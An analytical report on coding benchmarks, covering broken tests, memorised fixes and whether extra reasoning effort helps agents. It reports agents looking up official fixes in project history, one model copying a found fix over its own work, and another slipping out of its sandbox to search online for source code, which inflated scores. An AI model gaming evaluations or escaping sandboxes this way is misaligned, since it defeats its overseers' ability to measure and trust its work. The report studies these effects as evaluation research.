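In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they accepted only one way of writing the fix. One of these tasks comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, which includes a program that draws diagrams of other programs. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show type hints, the notes that programmers add to say, for example, that a value is text. The human fix did this with a new function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import a function of that name, even though the name does not appear in the issue. If a model puts the same logic in a function with another name, the test file stops with an import error before any test runs, and the task counts as failed even if the diagrams are correct.

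Another 18.8% had tests that were too broad, checking for behaviour that the task description left out. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three bugs in one function. The description covered only one, but the tests checked all three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

### Recalling a fix while thinking

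GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from the web framework Django, and its tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", noted that it was looking at a development version of Django 4.1, and concluded that the code probably dated from just before the change. It then decided to add the parameter because the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI traced the model's knowledge of the parameter to Django's release notes.

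A gain from reasoning is not necessarily a gain in engineering, because longer thinking can raise a score by helping a model use what it has memorised. A resolution rate doesn't distinguish this from better debugging. GPT-5.2 reasoned well, but about what the benchmark required. Without room to think, it would have been less likely to recall the parameter, compare version numbers and see that what it remembered applied. Programmers who know Django well also rely on memory, but nobody fixing the bug at the time could have read the release notes for a version that did not yet exist.

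One chain of thought can't show how common this is, so OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, with 15 turns to vary its approach. All three could reproduce some fixes or task descriptions. Given only a task's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the issue and the exact fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the old code word for word. GPT-5.2 produced the new condition in another Django fix, though from a hint that already contained part of the issue. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model could recall, so the exercise shows that the models had seen benchmark material but not how much it helped them.

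### How much memorisation adds to scores

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models an issue and the project's name, but no access to its files, and asked which file needed changing. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 named a correct file 76% of the time. On 245 similar tasks from seven other popular Python projects, such as NumPy and pandas, the models were right only about half the time (at most 53%, according to the paper's summary). They also did worse on newer issues from the benchmark's own projects. The pattern persisted when the researchers removed issues that contained file paths or import statements.

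Skilled Django developers know where Django keeps its code, so this test can't fully separate cheating from expertise. In a more direct test, the researchers showed models the lines just before each change in the human fix and asked them to continue. OpenAI's o3-mini reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% of tasks, the lowest rate, and Claude 4 Opus did so in 31.6%, the highest. Some of those passages may have been short enough to guess. Since o3-mini was the only OpenAI reasoning model in this test, its low rate suggests that training a model to reason doesn't necessarily make it recite more, though its small size may explain the result.

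Neither test measures how many tasks a model would fail if it could not rely on memory. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by disguising the repositories. They reworded each issue and renamed the project's own files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere. They also shuffled the order of definitions within files and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. After shuffling or rewriting code, they ran the tests to confirm that the bug remained and nothing else had broken.

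| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The last model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure, so its drop is probably larger than it would be on the full benchmark. The models kept between 75% and 92% of their original scores. Most of the loss came from the new names, while rewording the issue lowered scores by at most two points. The agents also needed many more steps, and over 80% of the extra steps were for finding and reading code. On one Django bug, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

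A disguise could also make a task harder because invented names are less informative than well-chosen ones. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise, which supports the view that the original drop came from lost familiarity. But that is only 19 tasks. If the disguise had cut the score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

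Anthropic concluded in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) that memorisation did not explain the model's improvement. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 80.8% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic used another Claude model to compare each patch with the human fix and estimate how likely the patch was to have been memorised. At a threshold that excluded 8 to 15% of the tasks, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points on each of three SWE-bench versions. Anthropic also reported gains on private benchmarks.

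The filter checks for copied code and comments, though, and could miss a model that has memorised what to build but writes it without copying the original code, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. Anthropic also found a sign that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks. When the company put the suspect tasks back, the older models' scores fell but Mythos Preview's stayed about the same.

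### The ceiling on SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the company's tests had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. The top score on Pro's 731 public tasks then reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

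An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI's coding agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the repository, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 to be broken. Some tests were too strict and others checked too little, while some prompts left out requirements or were misleading. In one task, a model that followed the instructions would fail because the description asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

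OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks overall were broken. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 70%. The top score was ten points higher, so the best model must have passed at least 75 or so of the broken tasks. Some of those passes are easy to explain, because a task is too easy to pass when its tests check too little. The calculation can allow for this by counting such tasks as passable.

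| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Highest score if every broken task is impossible | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks whose tests mainly check too little | about 30 | about 69 |
| Highest score if those can be passed | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Passes still unexplained at a score of 80.3% | about 26 | about 36 |

Weak tests therefore can't explain every pass. A model may sometimes have guessed an unstated requirement by following the conventions of nearby code. It may also have remembered the fix or found it. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models were copying solutions from the project's commit history, which records both past and later changes. The reviewers may also have been too quick to call some tasks broken.

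The data company Datacurve directly measured errors in SWE-Bench Pro's tests, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. It ran ten model configurations three times on 30 random tasks from the benchmark and had a language model judge each patch. The tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. At that rejection rate, a model that always wrote correct patches would score only 76%, which is also below 80.3%. However, 30 tasks is a small sample, and Datacurve makes a competing benchmark.

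By the same arithmetic, the broken tasks can explain only part of the rise. Even if the best model passed all of them, it must also have passed about 72% of the sound tasks, since (80.3 − 30)/70 = 0.72. The top model eight months earlier passed at most 33% of the sound tasks, a figure that assumes it failed every broken one. The score on sound tasks therefore rose by at least 39 points. That is a large gain, although better scaffolds and exposure to the fixes could account for part of it.

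### Why contest scores are better protected

A contest held after a model's training ends offers much better protection against memorisation, because its solutions weren't published in time to be included in the training data. Both o3's Codeforces rating and NVIDIA's 2026 Olympiad score had this protection. Contest tests also accept any correct program, so a solution won't fail just because it gives a function a different name from the one the tests expect.

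New problems can still resemble old ones. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that, for 78% of the Codeforces problems checked, the training text of the open model Olmo 3 contained semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in different words. Training on such duplicates raised benchmark scores, including on problems from the same benchmark that the model had not seen in any form. Practicing on similar problems, much as human contestants do, therefore teaches a model something, but perhaps only about that kind of problem.

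Exposure to public fixes inflates repository scores, so the true engineering gain in the earlier comparison with contest gains may have been even smaller than the published one. Faulty tests have the opposite effect, since they can hide real improvement. It is unknown which effect was larger for o1 and R1.

### Replies from the benchmarks' authors

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, responded to the criticism of Verified in a Hacker News discussion titled *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Press agreed that the benchmark was saturated at 93.9%, but argued that developers with lower scores still had room to improve on it. He said that all benchmarks eventually become saturated and that his team had already released new kinds of test.

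That reply doesn't address the broken tasks. If 82 of the 500 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and several commenters in the same discussion pointed out that models now score well above that. Either OpenAI's reviewers overstated the difficulty of some tasks or the models had help. An improvement from 85% to 94% may mostly reflect a better ability to meet unwritten requirements.

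In a later post on X, Press (2026) rejected the idea that public data makes such benchmarks invalid. He takes the fact that scores start near 0% as evidence that models don't memorise the answers. This is a fair reply to the strongest form of the charge, that exposure alone is enough to produce high scores, because the fixes were already public in 2023, when the best model resolved under 2% of tasks. But those early models often couldn't find the right file or write a valid patch, so they could have made little use of a fix they remembered. More capable models may get more out of what they remember.

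One of SWE-Bench Pro's creators wrote on Hacker News in September 2025 that choosing projects with restrictive licences was a "best attempt" at avoiding contamination in the public tasks, and that only the private commercial set offered true decontamination.

### Which comparisons hold up

Comparisons are most reliable between models from the same period that attempt the same tasks in the same scaffold. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, for example, share a base model, so they were trained on most of the same public code, and any impossible task counted against both. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible for them, excluding those tasks would raise R1's gain only from 7.2 points to 8.6. The comparison can't rule out that thinking helped R1 make better use of what both models had memorised.

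Changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, and Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, ran both models in the same simple command-line scaffold for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Claude scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%, though GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Testing models in the same scaffold removes one source of confusion, but that scaffold may suit one company's training better than another's.

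Scores from different years are much harder to compare, because the models, scaffolds and training data have all changed. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% on SWE-bench Verified and o1 scored 48.9%, but faulty tasks and memorisation could account for part of that gap. If GPT-5.5 passed all 82 faulty tasks and o1 passed none, their scores on the other 418 would be about 79% and 58%. If memorisation instead added 14 points to GPT-5.5's score, the largest drop that Chen and colleagues found, and none to o1's, the scores would be 68% and 49%. The two corrections overlap, since a model can pass a faulty task from memory. Either one leaves a gain of roughly 20 points, but GPT-5.5 was not among the models Chen and colleagues tested, and some of the gain may come from the scaffold.

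### What a sounder test would need

The best protection against memorisation is to write new tasks whose fixes have never been public. Datacurve did this for its benchmark DeepSWE, which is unrelated to Together AI's model of the same name. The benchmark has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects, according to the research group Epoch AI, and Datacurve never submitted its solutions to those projects. Hand-written checks test what the program does, not how the code is arranged, and agents work without internet access. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index, GPT-5.5 running in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 running in Anthropic's agent, which scored 73.

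Even gaps that small should be interpreted with caution. With 113 tasks and a score near 75%, the choice of tasks alone gives a standard error of about four percentage points. Running each task four times, as Datacurve does, reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts but doesn't make the sample of tasks larger.

Evaluators also have to stop agents from looking up the answer. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it blocks network access and deletes all project history from after the issue. CAIS added similar protections to SWE-Bench Pro after finding agents that searched the project's history or downloaded the repaired code.

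Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published score should come with an audit trail listing the tasks that reviewers removed, the unstated details that tests require and the steps taken against leaks. It would also include a second score for any cleaner subset of tasks. OpenAI published the totals from its two audits but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, other researchers could recalculate years of old scores on the sound tasks alone, with almost no extra work.

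To measure progress since o1, evaluators would also have to run old and new models on the same fresh tasks, in the same scaffold. That is becoming harder as companies withdraw their older models. Even sound tests leave out much of what a project's maintainers look for. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests.

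## Whether more thinking helps the same model in a real codebase

Comparing one model at different reasoning-effort settings is cleaner than comparing scores from different years, because a user can change how much the model thinks while keeping the same parameters, tasks and tools. Anything the model has memorised and any faulty tests also stay the same across settings.

Comparing the same model at different reasoning settings can't show how much reasoning training helped, because the model has had that training even when reasoning is switched off. A higher effort setting also does more than lengthen the reasoning, since the agent usually takes more steps and runs more tests, and it may look for someone else's solution.

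### SWE-Bench Pro with the fixes in reach and out of reach

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models at three to five effort settings each. Two of their four benchmarks, the 2026 AIME and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), ask for a single answer without tools. The other two test agents on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on a 44-task subset of SWE-Bench Pro, with four tasks from each of 11 repositories. Each model tried every AIME problem ten times per setting and every science question four times, but tried each agent task only once because of the budget.

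More thinking came with much higher scores on SWE-Bench Pro, but the agents could also look up the official fixes, because their copies of the projects still contained later history. From low effort to extra high, the highest setting the researchers could afford, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 61.4% to 77.3%, and the share of tasks on which it consulted the official fix rose from 15.9% to 75.0%. One task counted as resolved both with reasoning switched off and at extra high. With reasoning off, Sol worked out a fix from the issue and the code in 15 model calls, for $0.19. At extra high, it did the same work, then found the official fix and copied it over its own, for $1.00.

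The researchers then removed the history and restricted network access. At the extra high setting, Sol still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks, compared with 9.1% at low, but the restrictions blocked these attempts. Its score at extra high fell to 59.1%, the same as at low.

| Model, corrected SWE-Bench Pro | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest (extra high or max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
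| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.3% | 50.0% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.9% | 47.7% | 47.7% | 52.3% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0% | 56.8% | 52.3% | 47.7% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.0% | – | – | 54.5% | 43.2% |
| Inkling | 43.2% | 25.0% | 38.6% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 54.5% | – | 52.3% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.8% | 54.5% | – | 61.4% | 72.7% |

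Going from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest added an average of 26 percentage points in the original version and 8 in the corrected one, and the gain was smaller for all eight models. So about two-thirds of the apparent benefit of thinking depended on having access to the answers.

The remaining 8 points are uncertain. With 44 tasks and one run each, every score in the table has a standard error of about seven points, and the average gain has one of about five if the eight models are treated as a sample. The estimate may also be too low. The researchers followed the benchmark's rule of failing any run that cost more than $5, which penalises high effort most. Closing the network may have blocked legitimate documentation as well as the fixes. And if OpenAI's audit is right that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken, more thinking without access to the fixes won't help on many of those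 tasks.

### The same settings on mathematics

Sun and colleagues' figures allow a direct comparison with exam mathematics, using the same models and the same settings.

| Benchmark | Average gain, lowest to highest reasoning setting | Average gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 13 points | 1.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, original | 26 points | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 8 points | 0.4 |
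| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 9 points | 0.4 |

When models can't access the fixes, thinking raises the log-odds of success on SWE-Bench Pro about a quarter as much as on AIME. On the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the gain is about the same as on AIME. The one-quarter ratio is close to the ratio of DeepSeek-R1's engineering gains over V3 to its contest gains, although that comparison measured the effect of training and this one measures the effect of effort. The AIME figure is somewhat uncertain because several models score near 100%, where a few lucky answers change the log-odds a lot.

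The contrast is larger when models go from no reasoning to some. In the six models with both a "none" and a "low" setting, moving from "none" to "low" raised AIME scores by an average of 42 points and corrected SWE-Bench Pro scores by an average of 1 point.

Agents still need to think, but an agent with reasoning switched off can write its thoughts in its ordinary messages, and it can run another command instead of deducing something. On tasks that it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Running it with reasoning off cost 4.58 times as much, because each call sends the growing record of the task back to the model.

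Another experiment tests the value of thinking more directly, by deleting the thoughts. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) let Kimi K3 write its reasoning at each step of SWE-bench Verified, then deleted it before the model chose its next action. The success rate fell from 89.0% to 73.0%. When they deleted only repetition and padding, about 41% of the reasoning, the rate was 89.5%. The 16-point drop may overstate the value of thinking, since the model had learned to act with its reasoning available. Still, it suggests that Kimi K3's actions depended on much of what it wrote.

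### Repeated runs on tasks with unpublished fixes

The best evidence that more thinking helps in a codebase is in an appendix to Sun and colleagues' paper, which reanalyses the runs Datacurve released for DeepSWE, its benchmark of 113 long tasks with unpublished fixes. Each model ran four times per task at each setting, so chance affects the results much less than in the 44-task sample.

To study retries, the researchers took pairs of runs on the same task and counted a pair as a success if either run passed. The table gives the average for each model and the cost per task when the second run happens only if the first fails.

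| Model | Two tries at low | Low, then extra high | Two tries at extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |
| GLM-5.2 (high and max) | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) |

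With the number of tries held equal, the highest setting beat the lowest for all five models, by between 9 and 68 points. Sol gained 20 points on DeepSWE, about 1.0 in log-odds, after gaining nothing on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. Noise in the smaller sample could explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differ. SWE-Bench Pro's detailed requirements leave the model less to work out, and DeepSWE's tasks are long enough that a hasty attempt may stop too early. Neither explanation has been properly tested, but the DeepSWE gains are large enough to show that thinking longer can help with engineering.

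Sun and colleagues put more weight on the tasks a model solves at a lower setting and fails at a higher one. On Terminal-Bench, Sol gained 5 tasks and lost 8 between high and extra high effort. Each of the eight models failed at its highest setting on at least one task it had solved at its lowest. On DeepSWE, where a task counts as lost only if all four higher-effort runs fail, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and extra high.

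These losses are weaker evidence of harm than they look. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on any run, whatever the setting. The chance of a loss, where at least one of four runs passes at the lower setting and all four fail at the higher one, is (1 − 0.7^4) × 0.7^4, or about 18%. A benchmark with a few dozen such tasks will produce several losses from luck alone, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs occurred at rates comparable to chance. Users can still conclude that a higher setting isn't guaranteed to solve every task that a lower one could.

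### Twenty feature tickets in a Rails application

*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, September 2026) reports a test in which agents built new features instead of fixing bugs with known answers. The test used 20 feature tickets for Fizzy, an application written with the web framework Ruby on Rails. Each model tried every ticket three times at its default effort and three times at the highest setting tested.

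| Model | Settings | Runs solved, of 60 | Cost of 60 runs | Reasoning per step at the higher setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | medium → max | 21 → 32 (35% → 53%) | $150 → $398 | 3 to 8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium → max | 11 → 17 (18% → 28%) | $45 → $221 | 3 to 8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | medium → max | 0 → 16 (0% → 27%) | $1.69 → $29 | 3 to 8 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | high → max | 19 → 19 (32%) | $548 → $1,146 | not given |
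| Claude Opus 5 | high → max | 15 → 19 (25% → 32%) | $591 → $902 | 1.6 times |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | medium → max | 6 → 12 (10% → 20%) | $158 → $782 | not given |
| Grok 4.6 | high → extra high | 9 → 10 (15% → 17%) | $254 → $395 | 1.25 times |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | high → max | 7 → 10 (12% → 17%) | $23 → $33 | not given |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium → high | 17 → 14 (28% → 23%) | $175 → $191 | 1.03 times |

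(The range of 3 to 8 times covers OpenAI's models as a group.)

Three runs on one ticket aren't independent, because an agent that misunderstands a ticket once will often misunderstand it again. Treating each ticket as a single observation is safer than counting all 60 runs separately, and it leaves 20 changes in success rate per model. Their average needs to be about 2.1 standard errors from zero before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The standard error depends on how the extra successes are distributed. They are convincing if spread thinly over many tickets, but the same number concentrated on two or three could reflect something peculiar about those tickets.

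Luna's gain passes this test however its successes were spread across tickets. It started from zero, so its 16 successes must cover at least six tickets, and even the least favourable split gives 2.7 standard errors. Astra gained 11 successes, which gives between 2.1 and 4.8 standard errors if it lost none elsewhere, so its gain is probably real too. Sol and Muse Spark each gained six, which gives 1.5 to 2.9, and Opus 5 gained four, which gives 1.3 to 2.2. Those three gains can't be judged without the ticket-by-ticket results. The changes for Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini are too small to pass under any split.

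Gemini's drop is not evidence that more thinking hurts performance. Its "high" setting produced only 3% more reasoning per step, so the experiment barely varied how much the model reasoned. Kryukov and colleagues found that Gemini failed at the same spots on 16 of the 20 tickets at both settings, and that the three successes it lost were on tickets it had solved in only two of three attempts before.

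Fable's runs took about twice as long and cost twice as much, but it failed the same tickets on the same checks. OpenAI's models had more room to gain because they started from the medium setting, while Claude started from high. Still, the identical failures suggest that Fable's problem wasn't a lack of time.

Luna did much more work at its max setting, so "more thinking" is almost the wrong term for the change. At its default setting, it took 19 steps and 3 minutes per run, and the testers described it as guessing. At max, it took 90 steps and 19 minutes and ran the test suite five times as often. Some of its gain surely came from the extra testing.

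The Rails testers had the same problem with a leak as Sun and colleagues. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash first scored 37% at the max setting, which would have put it second. In 22 of those 60 runs, the model got around the sandbox and searched online for the application's source code. Those runs produced 14 of its 22 successes. After the testers fixed the leak and reran the whole set, the model scored 17% at max. Its score at the default setting was 12% both times. On both benchmarks, a leak made extra effort look far more useful than it was, because the agents exploited it much more at the higher setting.

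### What agents do with the extra effort

Sun and colleagues measured the cost of unneeded effort on tasks that a model solved at every setting. On those SWE-Bench Pro tasks, in the original version, Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at extra high, and its calls to the model rose from 14.7 to 28.4. The charge for reading text rose from $0.17 to $0.60, because the model rereads more in a longer trajectory. In the corrected version, the highest setting cost between 1.8 and 26 times as much as the lowest, depending on the model.

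Much of the extra activity is checking. Sun and colleagues had a language model label the steps in several hundred trajectories. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked their work more at high effort, both on tasks they passed at both settings and on tasks they failed at both. More checking doesn't help when the agent checks the wrong thing. In one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a repository. At max effort, it checked its work more often but also rewrote the project's history, which removed a commit that the grader required, while the lower-effort run passed.

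Zeng and colleagues tracked token use more closely, choosing Kimi K3 because it exposes its full chain of thought. They ran it at four thinking settings on four benchmarks, of which only SWE-bench Verified is about programming. The overall success rate rose from 69.7% at low to 78.4% at high, with no measurable further improvement at max. From low to high, 27% of the additional tokens went to tasks that the model went from failing to solving. From high to max, only 12% did, and 81% went to tasks whose outcome didn't change.

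At max, Kimi wrote 6.6 times as much reasoning as at low, and a language model acting as judge still considered an average of 66% of it useful. The judge marked the parts that the agent could have left out, such as repeated plans or explorations that led nowhere. On tasks solved at both high and max, the share of waste barely changed, from 23.7% to 24.9%, while the total cost rose by 62%. The agent did more work to solve the same tasks, though each step looked sensible.

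How the agent spends extra effort depends on the task. At higher effort settings in simulated customer service, Kimi thought longer per turn but took about the same number of turns. On SWE-bench Verified, it took more turns, and its reasoning increased most in verification. In every scaffold the researchers tried, it also tended to write out a version of the project's original fix from memory and later abandon it. The amount of reasoning also depends on the scaffold. On the same tasks at the same effort setting, Kimi wrote more than four times as much reasoning in one scaffold as in another.

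### When the highest setting scores lower

Researchers were worried about overthinking in software agents before these effort tests. Sun and colleagues cite *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025), which documented it as a conflict between reasoning and acting. They also note that higher effort reduced accuracy in most comparisons in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Those agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained models much more heavily as coding agents.

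The pattern appeared again with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Anthropic's own charts showed the model scoring slightly lower at the max setting than at the one below on two coding benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*. The testing company Vals.ai ran all five settings on Vibe Code Bench, and the model scored 76.7% at low, 82% at medium, 89.8% at high, 88.3% at extra high and 88.4% at max, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports. Vals.ai found that the top settings produced more complicated programs, which contained errors more often. The drop of 1.5 points from high to extra high is small compared with the 13-point rise from low to high, and could be chance.

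Raising the thinking setting from high to max did not lower the model's scores on puzzles. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 88.3% at high and 90.4% at max on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual patterns, and 97.5% at both settings on the easier ARC-AGI-1.

Opus 5's best setting seems to have been lower still on FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark of whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, cites Anthropic's system card for a score of 53.4% at medium effort on the 100 tasks of FrontierCode 1.1 Main. GPT-6 Astra reached 53.3% at max. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Cognition runs each model five times at every setting and publishes the result for the best setting. If Anthropic followed the same rule, the three settings above medium scored no higher. The size of any drop is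 harder to establish, because a leaderboard that shows only the best setting leaves out the other scores.

FrontierCode's scoring may explain why performance dropped on this benchmark in particular. It checks how many lines and files a patch touches, and a patch that breaks a limit the maintainer considers essential scores zero. The Decoder reports that Cheng-Yuan Lee, one of the benchmark's developers, described a task on which Opus 5 changed exactly one character at low effort. At extra high effort, it made the same fix and also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code. SWE-bench would give both patches full marks if the tests passed, but a maintainer may well prefer the one-character patch because there is less to review.

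Version 1.1 of FrontierCode gives zero to runs that consult sources containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, so models can't gain from looking up answers, which was one way effort raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro. But extra effort doesn't always lower scores on FrontierCode. The blog Critical Insights describes Claude Fable 5 as gaining steadily from higher effort settings on the benchmark's hardest tasks, and Astra's published score came from the max setting.

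### Raising effort only after a failure

If low effort is enough for many tasks and high effort helps on others, the obvious policy is to start low and go high only when the first attempt fails. Let c_L and c_H be the costs of an attempt at the low and high settings, and p_L the chance that the low attempt succeeds. The average cost of the policy is

c_L + (1 − p_L) × c_H

which is less than c_H whenever p_L is greater than c_L / c_H. With Sol's costs of $0.27 and $1.24, that ratio is 0.22, so the policy saves money if low effort solves more than about 22% of the tasks. In practice the threshold is higher, because the tasks that fail at low effort tend to be the hard ones, which also cost more at high effort.

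Sun and colleagues calculated what this policy would have achieved on their recorded runs. Compared with always using the highest setting, it would have cut the median cost by 25.3% on the AIME, 41.5% on the science questions and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, it would have raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. But it would have increased the cost on Terminal-Bench for four of the eight models, including by 88% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

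The researchers stress that the policy never solved fewer tasks than the highest setting, but their scoring guaranteed this. They counted a task as solved if either of two recorded runs solved it, and one of those runs used the highest setting. The fairer comparison gives both policies two tries. On DeepSWE, two tries at extra high beat the mixed policy for all five models, by between 3 and 14 points. Sol solved 79.9% of tasks with two tries at extra high, at $6.04 a task, and 76.8% with the mixed policy, at $3.80 a task.

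Counting the user's waiting time strengthens the case for starting with low reasoning effort. Sun and colleagues valued that time at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage, and assumed that the user does nothing else while the agent runs. This raises the cost of Sol's run from $1.24 to $4.62. On Terminal-Bench, the saving from the mixed policy with GPT-5.6 Terra grows from 4.8% to 19.5%. Many programmers do other things while an agent works, so the true figures probably lie between those with and without waiting time.

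A user could also let the model pick its own setting from the task description, which would avoid paying for a failed first attempt. When the researchers tried this, the models' choices did no better overall than random ones. Cutting an agent off when it has used too many tokens is worse. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* that an enforced token limit lowered the success rate of two open models on small bug-fixing exercises by 20 percentage points.

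Escalating after a failure requires a reliable way to detect the failure. In Sun and colleagues' calculation, the benchmark's grader detects it. A programmer with a bug report has the project's existing tests and any tests the agent writes, but these may not catch a patch that solves the wrong problem.

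## Whether agents fail for lack of thought or lack of information

Thinking lets an agent infer what follows from the material it has read, but it can't supply a requirement that is missing from that material. An agent that has read the export code and its date helper can work out why an Auckland invoice shows 2 March, even if nobody explains the bug. But however long it thinks about the code, it can't learn that the accounts department also wants the wrongly dated invoices reissued if the department has mentioned this only in a meeting.

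The benefit of reasoning for software engineering therefore depends on why agents fail. The table lists four causes, with the Auckland bug as the example.

| Cause of failure | Example | Would more thinking mend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't find the relevant code | It never opens the reminders module | Sometimes. Thinking can suggest a search, but the agent has to open the file to see the extra day |
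| The agent finds the code but misreads it | It reads the helper without noticing that the time of day disappears before the conversion | Usually, because the agent has everything it needs |
| Nobody has stated the requirement | The accounts department wants old invoices reissued | No, though thinking may prompt the agent to ask |
| The agent overlooks a stated requirement | The bug report also asks for a new test, and the agent forgets to write one | Usually, if the agent checks its work against the report |

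A resolution rate lumps all four together. To separate them, researchers have either studied where failed runs went wrong or changed what they told the agent and measured the difference.

### Where failed runs go wrong

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, compared 16,758 trajectories with the human fixes for the same tasks. For each failed run, they checked in turn whether the agent had opened at least half of the files that the human fix changed, viewed at least half of the changed functions, and edited at least half of them. If it had done all three, it had worked in the right place but written a wrong patch.

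On SWE-bench Verified with the SWE-agent scaffold, GPT-5 edited the right place but wrote a wrong patch in 68% of its failures. Only 11% came from not looking at the relevant files or functions. The four other capable models had similar results, which suggests that the models failed because of poor reasoning rather than missing information.

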